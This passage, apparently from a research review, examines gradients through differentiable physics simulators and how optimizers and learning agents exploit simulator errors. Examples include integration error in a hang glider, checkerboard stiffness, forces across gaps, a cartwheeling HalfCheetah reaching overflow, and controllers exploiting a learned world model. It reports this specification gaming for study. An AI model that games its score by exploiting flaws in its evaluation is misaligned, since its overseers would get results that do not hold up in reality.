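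In a chaotic system, small differences grow quickly until they change the outcome completely. Derivatives of neighbouring rollouts can be very large and have opposite signs, even when the average score changes gradually. Suppose the derivatives have a typical size of 1,000 and a mean near zero. A first-order estimate needs about a million samples to reduce its typical error to 1. If the score stays between −1 and 1 and the noise in a single parameter has a standard deviation of 0.1, a zeroth-order estimate needs at most 100 samples for the same error.

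Suh and colleagues credit Parmas and colleagues with identifying this effect in 2018, in policy search with a model of the environment, and with proposing to combine first-order and zeroth-order estimates. Metz and colleagues documented the effect in several fields in 2021. Suh and colleagues demonstrated it with a double pendulum, a standard chaotic system without contact, where the variance of the first-order estimate rose above that of the zeroth-order one as the rollouts became longer.

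Shu and colleagues used a simulated chain of masses and springs to measure how repeated contact affects derivatives. They launched the chain at a wall many times, changing the launch velocity by about one part in a million, and compared the derivatives of the total contact energy. With one wall, the chain bounced once and left, and the spread of the derivatives stayed roughly constant. With a second wall behind it, the chain kept bouncing, and the spread grew about seventyfold between 40 and 1,300 steps, doubling roughly every 200 steps.

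This growth does not establish chaos, because the team did not measure how fast neighbouring trajectories separate. They also caution that the test does not show that variance grows exponentially or prove that sensitivity grows only with repeated contact.

### Rounding changes the direction

Computers keep about seven significant digits of a number in single precision, which is common on graphics processors, and about 16 in double precision. Shu and colleagues calculated the same gradient in both formats for a chain of 24 masses joined by 23 springs and falling under gravity. They took the gradient with respect to the spring stiffnesses and used time steps of 1/60 of a second.

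They compared the directions of the two gradients using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular.

| Time steps | Cosine between the gradients | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | above 0.99 | small |
| 80 | 0.79 | 38° |
| 160 | 0.64 | 50° |
| 320 | 0.48 | 61° |

On other hardware, the cosine was 0.65 at 160 steps and 0.25 at 320 steps, so the loss of agreement is repeatable, though its exact size varies.

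Two further runs showed that the disagreement came from calculating the motion in single precision. The gradients agreed almost perfectly when the program calculated the motion in double precision and only the derivatives in single, but disagreed again when the precisions were swapped. At 80 steps, the two trajectories differed by about one part in 10,000 and the scores by at most about two parts in 10,000.

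When a score contains fine ripples, a small change in position can greatly change its derivative. For example, the ripples in the score $\theta + 0.0001\sin(20{,}000\,\theta)$ change it by at most 0.0001, but its derivative ranges from −1 to 3. Moving $\theta$ by 0.00016 can take the derivative from one extreme to the other.

Checking the size of the gradient would not have revealed the problem. The sensitivity of the final positions varied by a factor of only 15 over 300 steps, far less than the explosive growth programmers often look for. The limit of about 80 steps applies to this chain and will differ in other simulators. Shu and colleagues did not test whether optimization still improves beyond that limit. It might, because a gradient with a large error in direction can still be useful.

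### Shortening the differentiated horizon

Short-Horizon Actor-Critic (SHAC), introduced by Xu and colleagues in 2022, limits both the growth of sensitivity and the build-up of rounding errors by differentiating only a short part of a rollout. After $h$ steps, it replaces the remaining rewards with a prediction from a value function, a neural network of the kind that the hide-and-seek agents used. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, the optimizer maximizes

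$$\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} r_t + V(s_h),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $V(s_h)$ is the predicted reward from then on. The derivative passes through $h$ steps of the simulator and then through the network. If each step enlarges differences by 1 per cent, 30 steps enlarge them by only 35 per cent.

The value function can also smooth the score, because its prediction doesn't have to reproduce every jump in the later rollout. But errors in that prediction enter the gradient, and the optimizer depends heavily on it when the window is too short. Using a long window brings back the sensitivity. Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic (AHAC), a variant from 2024, sets where the rollout is cut based on the observed dynamics instead of using a fixed number of steps.

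If the samples miss a slope within the window, shortening the window does not restore it. For example, if a throw just clears a wall after ten steps, its derivative still omits the wall even when the window is only 20 steps long.

### Zero derivatives before contact

Sometimes the correct derivative is zero. In another test, Shu and colleagues launched the chain toward a wall at 60 different speeds and measured the total contact energy over 120 steps. At the five lowest speeds, the chain did not reach the wall, so a small change in speed did not change the energy.

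They note that this doesn't by itself show that optimization would fail. An optimizer minimizing contact energy has already succeeded when there is no contact. The zero gradient becomes a problem if success requires contact and nothing else in the score leads the optimizer toward it. A reward for getting closer to the wall would provide a nonzero gradient.

A similar problem can occur while bodies are touching. In Le Lidec, Montaut and colleagues (2024), *Highly-Efficient Differentiable Simulation for Robotics*, the derivative of a contact force depends on which of three modes the contact is in:

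- **Separating.** The force is zero and so is its derivative.
- **Sticking.** The force changes by whatever amount keeps the contact point still.
- **Sliding.** The force changes along the limit that friction sets and continues to oppose the sliding.

Suppose a 1 kg block can resist a sideways push of up to 5 N, and the score is the distance it slides. At 6 N, an extra newton adds 1 m/s² to its acceleration. At 3 N, friction rises to cancel any small increase in the push, so the derivative of the distance is zero. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 N to the 3 N push moves the block in only about 2 per cent of samples. In 79 per cent of ten-sample batches, the block never moves. This is empirical bias again, although the score has no jump.

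### A wrong derivative or a poor guide?

The remedy depends on whether the derivative is wrong or merely unhelpful. Some programs do return wrong derivatives. Shu and colleagues give a small example that uses $\max(x,0)$, a function that often appears in contact models because a contact force sets in only after bodies touch. The expression

$$\max(x,0) - \max(-x,0)$$

equals $x$, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. Many differentiation tools take the derivative of $\max(x,0)$ at zero to be 0, and at that point they return 0 for the whole expression. An unfinished contact solver can also cause a mismatch if the program differentiates the equation that the solver was trying to satisfy.

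The usual test is to run the simulation twice with slightly different inputs and compare the change in score with the derivative. This can find programming errors, but it misses some misleading gradients. In the bouncing-ball example with an elastic floor, the test would usually agree with the derivative even though its sign is wrong, because the ball reverses at the same time step in both runs.

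Calculating the moment of impact corrects the error for an isolated impact if the sequence of collisions stays the same. Shu and colleagues note that grazing impacts and simultaneous impacts need separate treatment. The sequence can also change abruptly. They cite work from 2000 in which Popović and colleagues simulated a particle bouncing off a polygon. The particle's path varied smoothly with the starting conditions until it struck a different side, at which point the path changed abruptly.

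Different checks therefore reveal different problems:

| Problem | Is the derivative correct for the program? | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in the score | Yes, away from the jump itself | Compare with a zeroth-order estimate |
| Very steep contact | Yes | Compare with a zeroth-order estimate, then add samples |
| Impact moved to the end of a time step | Yes, but wrong for the physics | Change the start by more than one step's travel |
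| No contact, or a contact that sticks | Yes | Try changes large enough to start contact or sliding |
| High sensitivity over a long rollout | Yes | Compare the spread of the two estimates |
| Rounding | Only approximately | Repeat the calculation in higher precision |

Le Lidec and colleagues' method differentiates the contact equations without softening them, which removes one source of wrong derivatives. It takes 5 microseconds for an arm with seven joints and 95 microseconds for a humanoid with 36 degrees of freedom, which they report is at least 100 times faster than alternatives such as automatic differentiation. But the derivative still describes only the current contact mode, so it is still zero for the block that sticks at 3 N.

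## What do gradient-based optimizers exploit?

Derivatives often miss errors that set in abruptly, but they can lead an optimizer to exploit errors that grow smoothly. If a slightly larger error gives a slightly better score, the gradient points toward it, as in the bouncing-ball example. The best-documented cases come from structural design and from trajectory optimization, in which an optimizer plans a whole motion in advance.

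### Forces without contact

Rigid contact gives an optimizer no useful derivative until two bodies touch, so developers often soften the contact model. *Dojo* (Howell, Le Cleac'h et al., 2022) describes three side effects of soft contact in MuJoCo: bodies overlap, forces act across gaps, and objects slide when friction should hold them still. In the paper's drop test, MuJoCo simulated an Atlas humanoid at 65 steps per second, and the robot's feet sank centimetres into the floor. This rate put MuJoCo at a disadvantage, because it typically needs hundreds of steps per second or more.

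*Contact-Implicit Trajectory Optimization Based on a Variable Smooth Contact Model* (2018) gives a simple formula for a force across a gap:

$$\gamma = k\,e^{-\alpha\phi},$$

where $\phi$ is the gap, $k$ is the force at the moment of touching and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the force fades with distance. With $k$ at 100 N and $\alpha$ at 100 per metre, a robot hand 3 cm from a block pushes it with 5 N. If the block weighs 1 kg and its friction coefficient is 0.3, it accelerates at 2 m/s² although nothing touches it. Moving the hand 1 mm closer increases the force by about 10 per cent, so the derivative points toward the block.

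Softened friction also allows motion that should not occur. When friction grows in proportion to sliding speed, an object at rest receives none. On a 10-degree slope, with a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a slip tolerance of 10 mm/s, an object that should stay still creeps downhill at 3.5 mm/s.

Several planning methods add false forces on purpose. Paulus and colleagues describe contact-invariant optimization (2012), which applies contact forces between bodies that are not colliding. *Long Horizon Planning through Contact using Discrete Search and Continuous Optimization* (2022) uses virtual forces to help the optimizer find places where a robot can brace itself against its surroundings to make up for weak motors. A penalty on the virtual forces then pushes the plan back toward rigid contact. In the 2018 method, the optimizer adjusts $k$ along with the motor torques. The values of $k$ start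 large, and a penalty shrinks them as the plan improves.

The penalty does not always eliminate forces that act from a distance. *Tuning-Free Contact-Implicit Trajectory Optimization* (2020) uses the term "infeasible trajectories" for motions that complete the task using such forces. These motions are simulator exploits by the definition used here, although the researchers introduced the false force themselves and know to look for it. *A Smooth Analytical Formulation of Collision Detection and Rigid Body Dynamics* (2025) accepts mildly unphysical forces in order to get derivatives that can guide an optimizer to new contacts.

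### Steering into integration error

*Integration Error Regularization in Direct Optimal Control using Embedded Runge Kutta Methods* (Harzer, De Schutter and Diehl, 2025) documents an exploit that involves no contact. In its smallest example, a quantity $x$ starts at 1 and decays according to $\dot x = -ux$. The optimizer chooses a constant $u$ between 0 and 30 to maximize $x$ after one second. The exact result is $e^{-u}$, so the best choice is $u=0$.

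The program covered the whole second in one step of a four-stage Gauss–Legendre integrator, a method that is very accurate when the step is short enough. For this equation, the integrator returns

$$x(1) = \frac{1-\frac{u}{2}+\frac{3u^2}{28}-\frac{u^3}{84}+\frac{u^4}{1680}}{1+\frac{u}{2}+\frac{3u^2}{28}+\frac{u^3}{84}+\frac{u^4}{1680}}.$$

| $u$ | Computed $x(1)$ | Exact $x(1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
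| 6 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 0.27 | 0.0000000000001 |

Above about $u=6$, faster decay raises the computed result. Harzer and colleagues' optimizer stayed at 0 when it started there, but moved to 30, the largest value allowed, when it started at 10.

The false solution is poor even by the program's own standard, since $u=0$ scores almost four times as high. A random search of 50 values between 0 and 30 would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding a better one. The optimizer reached the false solution because it followed the local slope.

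Their larger example is a hang glider that crosses a thermal updraft. It starts 1,000 m above the ground and must travel as far as possible before reaching 900 m at a set velocity. The optimizer adjusts the lift in 30 intervals, which gives a best distance of 1,247 m. At its starting speed, the glider would cover that distance in about 94 seconds, so each interval lasts roughly three seconds.

With one step of Heun's method per interval, the optimizer produced violent changes in lift that increased the integration error, which improved the score. When the team ran the same controls through an accurate simulation, the glider behaved completely differently. Only the accuracy of the simulation had changed, so this is strong evidence of an exploit.

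Their remedy makes the error part of the score. Heun's method computes the rate of change at the start of a step, $k_1$, and at a predicted end, $k_2$, and moves at their average. The simpler Euler method uses $k_1$ alone. For a step of length $h$, the two results differ by

$$\hat e = \frac{h}{2}(k_1-k_2),$$

and the optimizer pays a penalty that grows with the square of this difference. With the best penalty setting, the objective was 3 per cent worse than with a more accurate integrator and no penalty, but each iteration took 0.4 ms instead of 1.2 ms. The penalty can still miss an error if both methods make the same mistake.

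An optimizer can also exploit the gaps between the points at which a program checks a plan. *Time-optimal control with direct collocation and variable discretization* (2020) describes a search for the fastest motion within set limits, in which the planned curve saved time by breaking those limits between the checked points. The motion may still have obeyed the equations of mechanics, so the fault lies partly in how the program enforced the task's limits. Nie and Kerrigan (2025), in *Reliable Solution to Dynamic Optimization Problems using Integrated Residual Regularized Direct Collocation*, find that standard methods of this type can leave large errors between the checked points in difficult problems, though such errors alone do not show that an optimizer benefited from them.

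### Checkerboards that look stiff

Structural topology optimization is used to decide where to place a limited amount of material. The program divides a plate into small squares called finite elements, gives each a density between 0 and 1, and computes the stiffness of the whole plate. Early designs often contained checkerboard patches of solid and empty squares. In 1995, Díaz and Sigmund traced the pattern to the use of coarse finite elements, which makes its computed stiffness too high.

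Real squares that touch only at their corners cannot pass a load to one another, but in the program neighbouring elements share their corner points, and a shared point can transmit a force of any size. When the checkerboard stretches evenly, the two solid squares at each shared point pull on it with equal and opposite forces, so every point is in balance. The sheet therefore has half the stiffness of a solid sheet while using half the material, and no real arrangement of that much material can be stiffer.

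Derivatives lead to the pattern without any jump. Many programs make the stiffness of an element proportional to the cube of its density, to discourage densities between empty and solid. Suppose the densities alternate between $0.5+\delta$ and $0.5-\delta$. Relative to a solid sheet, the computed stiffness is

$$\tfrac12\big[(0.5+\delta)^3+(0.5-\delta)^3\big] = 0.125+1.5\,\delta^2.$$

An even grey sheet, with $\delta=0$, has a stiffness of 0.125. Any slight unevenness raises the stiffness, and the gradient then increases the contrast until the pattern is fully black and white, with a stiffness of 0.5. The amount of material stays the same.

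Like the stacked carbon atoms, the checkerboard is a simulator exploit that involves no motion, but it is spread over thousands of elements that each contribute a little. A gradient method can adjust all of them at once. Random changes could produce the pattern too, but only by improving it piece by piece.

### Two derivatives of an unfinished solver

When a solver stops early, a programmer can differentiate either the steps it took or the equation it was meant to solve. The two derivatives differ because a parameter can affect both the true solution and how close the solver gets to it.

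For example, suppose a force of 1 stretches a spring of stiffness $k$ by a distance $x$, so that $kx=1$. A simple solver starts at $x=0$ and repeats

$$x \leftarrow x+0.5\,(1-kx)$$

four times. With $k=1$ it returns 0.9375 instead of 1. If someone fits $k$ so that the program returns 1, the answer is 0.913. The fit is perfect, but the stiffness is 9 per cent too low and compensates for the unfinished solution. Researchers who wanted to measure a real spring would have been misled by a simulator error.

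At $k=1$, differentiating the four executed steps gives $-0.69$. Differentiating the equation at the solver's last value gives $-0.94$, because this leaves out how stiffness affects the solver's progress. The derivatives have the same sign, so following either would eventually lead to the wrong stiffness here. With many springs, the two gradients can point in quite different directions.

Shu and colleagues tested the difference on a hanging chain of 16 masses over 12 time steps. The optimizer took 120 gradient steps, adjusting the stiffness of every spring to bring the chain to a target shape. They repeated this for 40 random chains and three kinds of target. The table gives the median final loss as a fraction of the starting loss. A sweep is one pass of the solver over all the masses.

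| Target | Sweeps per time step | Derivative of executed steps | Derivative of equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the same unfinished solver | 1 | 0.014 | 0.11 |
| Made by the same unfinished solver | 4 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Made by a fully converged solver | 1 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Made by a fully converged solver | 4 | 0.0023 | 0.46 |
| Made by a fully converged solver | 16 | 0.052 | 0.053 |
| Shape that no stiffnesses can produce | 1 | 0.00082 | 0.47 |
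| Shape that no stiffnesses can produce | 4 | 0.00039 | 0.00074 |

When the solver ran four sweeps and the target came from a converged solution, optimizing with the derivative of the executed steps left about 200 times less loss. When the same four-sweep solver had produced the target, the choice of derivative made no clear difference. In that case the true stiffnesses reproduce the target exactly, so the optimizer has no solver error to compensate for. Shu and colleagues attribute the large gap to the optimizer compensating for the unfinished solution.

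The results support the inference that only the derivative of the executed steps contains information about how the parameters can offset solver error, but they don't isolate that effect. With one sweep, this derivative also did better on targets that required no compensation. A low loss also doesn't show that the fitted stiffnesses are correct, which would matter if the goal were to measure them. The more faithful derivative may just be better at finding incorrect stiffnesses that fit the target.

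### Scoring with one contact model and differentiating another

A designer can keep the simulated contact hard and soften only the derivative. Paulus and colleagues' "contacts from distance" does this: the simulation runs unchanged, while the derivative includes forces across gaps. Dojo achieves something similar through its solver, which approaches hard contact through a series of softer problems. These replace the rule that either the gap $\phi$ or the impulse $\lambda$ must be zero with

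$$\phi\lambda = \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that shrinks as the solver proceeds. The program stores one of the softer solutions and takes the derivative there.

When the hand is 3 cm from the block, the block stays at rest in the hard simulation, so the optimizer earns no reward directly from the false 5 N push. The soft derivative nevertheless indicates that moving the hand closer would help. The optimizer can still exploit errors in the hard simulation itself, such as an energy gain during a bounce, if the soft derivative happens to lead to them.

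Shu and colleagues warn that this separation can produce a direction that is not the gradient of the simulated score, or of any score. An optimizer that only follows this direction can therefore stop at a point that is not a good solution under either contact model. The unsoftened derivative of Le Lidec and colleagues avoids the mismatch but cannot guide a hand toward a block it has not touched.

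### Averaging over nearby contacts

Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, keep the contact stiff and average its derivatives over nearby states. They trained a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to imitate four 15-second human motions: running, jumping, fighting and dancing. Their contact model multiplies each impulse by

$$s(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa d}},$$

where $d$ is the depth of overlap, or minus the gap if the bodies are apart, and $\kappa$ sets the stiffness. If $d$ is in metres, a foot 1 cm above the floor receives 38 per cent of the full impulse at $\kappa=50$ and 5 per cent at $\kappa=300$.

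Whenever a contact force exceeds 400 N, which is more than the robot's weight, the program makes ten copies of the robot. It shifts the position and velocity of the limb in contact at random in each copy, typically by about 1 cm and 2 cm/s. All ten copies then receive the same actions for two control steps. After each step, the program averages their states to obtain the reward and choose the next action, and the gradient passes through the average. The main simulation continues from the final average.

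The method therefore changes the simulated motion as well as the derivative. If five copies leave the floor at 1 m/s and five stay on it, the average robot rises at 0.5 m/s, although no copy moves at that speed. A controller could in principle learn to benefit from such states. Aditya and colleagues write that they do not soften the simulated dynamics, which is true of each copy but not entirely of the average.

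The effect of stiffness was tested by training controllers at three settings and running them in MuJoCo, with five runs for each of the four motions.

| $\kappa$ in training | Falls in MuJoCo, out of 20 | Extra foot overlap in training |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 10.6 to 13.5 mm |
| 100 | 16 | 8.1 to 10.8 mm |
| 300 | 0 | 2.9 to 3.4 mm |

The controllers trained on soft contact depended on it. They may have exploited it to score better, since a soft floor could plausibly make the motions easier to imitate by cushioning each landing. Or they may have merely adapted to it, as can happen with an incorrect motor model. Comparing their rewards on the soft floor with those of the controllers trained on stiff contact would help to separate these explanations.

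For jumping, the comparison PPO controller found a different shortcut, which was to keep both feet on the ground. Its average position error in MuJoCo was still slightly smaller than that of the controller that jumped (18.0 cm against 18.6 cm). This is a weakness of the error measure that correct physics would not fix.

### What does success on a robot show?

Aditya and colleagues also ran the stiffly trained controllers on a real G1 without further training, and the robot performed the learned motions. Their evidence consists of videos, without success counts or measured tracking errors. Four-legged robots have also walked with controllers from differentiable simulators. In one case that Shu and colleagues describe, a conventional simulator ran the forward simulation, and the gradient came from a model that treated the robot as a single rigid body.

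These successes show that the controllers don't depend completely on a large simulator error, but they could still benefit from smaller ones, such as an error that makes a robot slightly faster in simulation than on hardware. The controller's feedback can further hide the difference between simulation and hardware by correcting for unexpected motion. Rerunning the controller in a corrected simulator would be a better test.

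The task also affects how much an optimizer can gain by exploiting simulator errors. In the G1 experiments, the reward came from matching a recorded human motion, so an error that launched the robot across the room would have lowered the score. An optimizer rewarded for speed or distance has more to gain from such an error.

### Why are so few cases on record?

No published exploit as striking as box surfing appears to come from training a controller through a differentiable simulator. This is probably partly because gradients miss some exploits. The derivative does not indicate a numerical overflow before it happens, and empirical bias can hide a jump in contact. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the hang glider and the checkerboards show that gradients can lead to simulator errors.

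Many tasks used with gradient-based optimizers also offer fewer contact errors to exploit. *Learning Vision-Based Agile Gap Traversal* (Gerdpratoom, Sun et al., 2026) trained a quadrotor to fly through a tilted gap with 6 cm to spare on each side, and the controller worked in real flight. Its flight equations include thrust and gravity but no contact forces, so a collision cannot throw the aircraft forward. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (Deng, 2026) compared gradients with PPO on four tasks with deliberately smooth rewards and deterministic motion. In one, an arm-reaching task, the program computed the hand's position from the joint angles. These choices suit gradient methods, but they remove many of the simulator faults that evolved creatures and hide-and-seek agents exploited.

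Gradient methods often need far fewer rollouts than model-free reinforcement learning, which remains the usual way to train dynamic robot skills, so they also have fewer chances to trigger a rare fault. In the G1 experiments, Aditya and colleagues needed less than a tenth as many samples as PPO to reach comparable rewards.

Finally, researchers in different fields use different terms for the same kind of event. Harzer and colleagues write about "spurious" solutions, contact-planning researchers about infeasible trajectories, and structural engineers about checkerboards. They treat these as numerical defects to remove, whereas artificial life researchers collected theirs as stories. Softer tasks and this difference in reporting are the explanations with the most direct support, but nobody appears to have measured how much each contributes.

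## Do different methods find the same exploits?

The exploits described so far come from different simulators, bodies and scores, so differences between them may not come from the search method. A direct test would run evolutionary search, a policy gradient and an optimizer that uses the simulator's derivatives on the same task, and count how often each finds the same simulator error. None of the studies in this section does that. Several compare evolution with policy gradients, and one compares planning with and without derivatives, but none adds a known physics bug to the simulator and measures how often each method finds it.

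### What a fair comparison holds fixed

| Hold fixed | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Simulator and time step | Only one method faces the error |
| Body | One search can shrink a limb to reach a fault and the other cannot |
| Controller | One network is too small to produce the exploit |
| Score | A loophole in one score makes the physics exploit unnecessary |
| Noise | One method's noise hides an exploit that needs exact values |
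| Compute | One method has more chances to trigger a rare fault |

Noise levels are hard to match across methods because evolution strategies perturb the controller's parameters and policy gradients perturb its actions, so equal standard deviations do not mean equal disturbance. Researchers could instead choose noise levels that lower the score of an ordinary gait by the same amount.

The time step affects learning as well as physics. If the controller picks a new action at every step, halving the step doubles the number of noisy actions in a rollout. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) shows that the variance of a simple policy-gradient estimate grows nearly in proportion to the number of actions, while that of evolution strategies does not. With a shorter time step, a policy gradient might therefore miss an exploit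 because learning became harder, even if the physics error were still large enough to exploit. Experimenters can avoid this problem by shortening only the simulator's internal step and keeping the interval between actions constant.

The shape of a planted error would also affect which methods find it. If a floor doubles the speed of anything that lands on one small tile, derivatives taken elsewhere on the floor contain no information about where the tile is. They do show the direction to the tile if the speed gain grows smoothly toward it. A test with only one of these floors would favour one method.

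Researchers would also need many runs of each method. If two methods each had a 50 per cent chance of finding an exploit in any run, a gap as large as seven finds in ten runs against three would still occur about 12 per cent of the time. A method that never finds the exploit in ten runs could have a true rate as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

### Gaits that only one method showed

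Salimans and colleagues compared evolution strategies with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the controller. Both methods trained networks of the same size on a set of MuJoCo tasks. Evolution strategies needed 0.3 to 7.9 times as many time steps as TRPO to match its final score, depending on the task.

In a separate task, humanoids trained to walk with evolution strategies developed a wide variety of gaits, including walking sideways and backwards. The paper reports that such gaits "are never observed with TRPO" and attributes this to different exploration. It doesn't state how many TRPO humanoids the team watched.

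Walking sideways or backwards is surprising but physically possible, since a real body can do it too. A simulator error might have made one of these gaits slightly faster, but the gaits as described can be explained without one. The result is evidence that the two methods can converge on different solutions, but it doesn't show whether they would converge on different exploits.

Some of the difference may also come from details that are not essential to either method. For the hopping and swimming tasks, Salimans and colleagues let evolution strategies choose each action from only ten values, which made the behaviour more varied. They also replaced raw scores with ranks before each update, which kept a single very high score from dominating it. If the best ordinary gait scores 100, an exploit that scores 101 has the same influence as one that scores 10,000.

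*Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Milano and Nolfi, 2022) comes closer to a fair comparison. Milano and Nolfi trained two simulated walkers, Hopper and Walker2d, with the same kind of evolution strategies and with PPO, the policy-gradient method from the hide-and-seek experiment. Both methods used the PyBullet simulator, the same scoring and the same number of simulated steps, with ten runs each, but PPO's networks were larger.

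One version of the score rewarded progress toward the destination. The other, standard version added a bonus for staying upright.

| Method | Without the upright bonus | With the upright bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | Walks | Stands still |
| PPO | Falls after a few steps | Travels further than without it |

Standing still would earn the bonus under correct physics too, so the flaw is in the score, not the simulator. Evolution strategies converged on standing still, while PPO needed the bonus to learn to walk at all. The same score can therefore harm one method and help the other. Simulator errors could plausibly do the same, but Milano and Nolfi did not test that.

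They suggest that PPO's noisy actions explain part of the difference, because strong random pushes make the controller's task harder. But their results with two other reinforcement-learning algorithms show that noise cannot be the whole explanation. Soft Actor-Critic, which also uses noisy actions, learned to walk in most runs without the bonus. TD3, which uses a deterministic controller, failed on Walker2d without it.

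In the Atari games *Centipede* and *Breakout*, agents trained with evolution strategies moved to one spot and stayed there for most of the game. PPO agents kept moving, because the noise in their actions would have knocked them off any exact position. Staying in one spot gave a very high score in *Centipede* but a mediocre one in *Breakout*. A simulator exploit that works only from one exact position should likewise be easier to find with evolution strategies than with PPO.

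### Tolerance for small changes

Evolution strategies maximize the average score of many randomly perturbed controllers. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes how this favours controllers that still work after small random changes to their parameters.

The team tested this on MuJoCo's humanoid with evolution strategies, TRPO and a genetic algorithm, which copies and mutates the best controllers as Sims's program did. They took ten controllers from each method, each scoring about 6,000. They made 1,000 randomly changed copies of each controller and divided the copies' median score by the original's score.

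When their parameters were randomly changed, controllers from evolution strategies kept the most of their score and those from the genetic algorithm kept the least, with controllers from TRPO, a policy gradient method, in between. The genetic algorithm came last even when the changes were as small as its own mutations, which were about nine times smaller than the noise in evolution strategies. On this measure, the two evolutionary methods therefore differed more from each other than either did from TRPO.

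The paper does not report any simulator exploits, but its result suggests that the genetic algorithm would be more likely than evolution strategies to keep an exploit that small parameter changes can break. Suppose an exploit works only while ten parameters each stay within 0.02 of their ideal values, and otherwise scores nothing. Evolution strategies used noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, so about 2 per cent of the perturbed controllers would still perform the exploit. It would have to score about 45 times as much as a gait that tolerates the noise to have a higher average. The genetic algorithm's mutations were smaller, so nearly every copy would still perform the exploit.

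Lehman and colleagues also compared evolution strategies with a method that estimates the slope from tiny changes, using simple two-dimensional scores. On a smooth score, this slope is nearly the derivative that a differentiable simulator would return. Evolution strategies with wide noise stopped early on a narrowing ridge of rising scores because too many of the perturbed points fell off the sides, while the slope-following method followed it to the end. Evolution strategies could cross a flat gap with zero score to reach a better region, but the slope-following method could not.

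Which method finds an exploit should therefore depend on how the score changes around it. Derivatives are well suited to following a smooth, narrow ridge to an exploit, while large random changes are better suited to crossing a flat gap to reach one.

These experiments used different amounts of compute. Each humanoid took a million rollouts to train with evolution strategies and about 62 million with the genetic algorithm. TRPO used 21.5 million time steps. If a full rollout lasts 1,000 steps, evolution strategies used up to a billion time steps per humanoid. If a fault appeared by chance once in 100 million steps, a 21.5-million-step TRPO run would have about a 19 per cent chance of triggering it, and a billion-step run would almost certainly do so. Evolution might therefore find more faults simply because it runs for more steps.

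### A cheetah that cartwheeled

The best-documented case of an optimizer breaking MuJoCo involves a method outside the three families. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) used automatic search to tune the settings of a planner called PETS, such as its learning rate and how far ahead it plans. PETS trains neural networks to predict what MuJoCo will do, tests many sampled action sequences on those networks, and carries out the best one in MuJoCo.

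The task was HalfCheetah, in which a flat, two-legged body with six motors must move to the right as fast as possible. Most agents learned to run, but some learned to cartwheel continuously and reached much higher speeds. In some runs the speed grew until MuJoCo failed with an overflow error.

The scores are mainly forward speed added up over 1,000 steps, so an ordinary fast run, which scores about 10,000, averages roughly 10 m/s. The five best agents in one experiment scored about 50,000 on average, which corresponds to roughly 50 m/s (180 km/h).

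In a blog post about their paper *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) write that the agent first learned to turn a stumble into a cartwheel, then chained cartwheels together to gain speed. MuJoCo eventually issued a warning that an acceleration had become infinite, undefined or extremely large.

A slow cartwheel is a surprising but legitimate solution, because a real machine could do one and the score did not require running. The unlimited speed is a simulator fault, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a bug in the HalfCheetah environment. Speeds in between are harder to classify. With a 10 ms time step, a body moving at 50 m/s travels half a metre per step, so contact errors may have added speed long before the overflow. Replaying the cartwheels with a much shorter time step would show how much, but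 neither account reports such a test.

The overflow itself stopped training and did not help the agent. By contrast, an overflow in Feldt's brake simulator erased the stress and produced an almost perfect score.

### Two robots that stopped using their feet

Dharna and colleagues argue that evolution and reinforcement learning routinely find similar exploits. As an example, they compare the humanoid that travelled on its hips with an evolved six-legged robot.

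Batra and colleagues trained the humanoid with Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence (PPGA), which improves controllers with policy gradients while also searching for controllers that behave differently from one another. The program measured the fraction of the rollout that each foot spent on the ground and looked for gaits with every combination of values. The researchers had assumed that the two values could not both be near zero. Once they removed the limit on how low the torso could drop, the humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air.

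The six-legged robot's exploit came from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best candidate of each behavioural type instead of a single overall winner. The robot flipped upside down and moved quickly without its feet touching the ground.

The two searches produced strikingly similar results, but both were also designed to collect many different gaits. Cully and colleagues, who ran the six-legged experiment, also sorted gaits by how long each foot touched the ground. Suppose a program divides each foot's contact time into five bands. Two feet then give 25 combinations and six feet give 15,625, and in both cases one combination has almost no contact for any foot. A search that tries to fill every combination will look for a gait that barely uses the feet, whichever optimizer it uses. An ordinary policy gradient that maximizes speed doesn't specifically search for such a gait.

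Neither gait needs a physics error. A real robot can slide on its hips or crawl on its back, so both are lawful surprises under the definitions used here. The hip-sliding humanoid uses friction to push itself forward, though, so a friction error might change its speed.

Other pairs of cases are better evidence that different methods can exploit the same type of simulator error. Overlap between objects in contact propelled Cheney's evolved soft robots and probably let policy-gradient agents push a ramp through a wall. Integration error helped both Sims's evolved swimmers and the hang glider that Harzer and colleagues optimized with derivatives. But each case comes from a different simulator, so we can't tell from them how often each method would find the same fault.

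### Optimizers inside learned simulators

Learned simulators are neural networks trained on recorded examples to predict the next state, and researchers use them in place of a physics engine. Unlike a physics engine, which applies the same rules everywhere, a learned simulator can be badly wrong in situations its examples did not include. An optimizer that reaches such a situation can earn rewards that exist only in the network's predictions.

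In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller inside a neural network that imitated a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. They used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that adapts the size and direction of its random changes. The controller learned movements that stopped the predicted fireballs from forming. These movements don't stop fireballs in the real game, so this is a clear exploit of the learned simulator, although the simulator's error was in the game's rules more than in physics.

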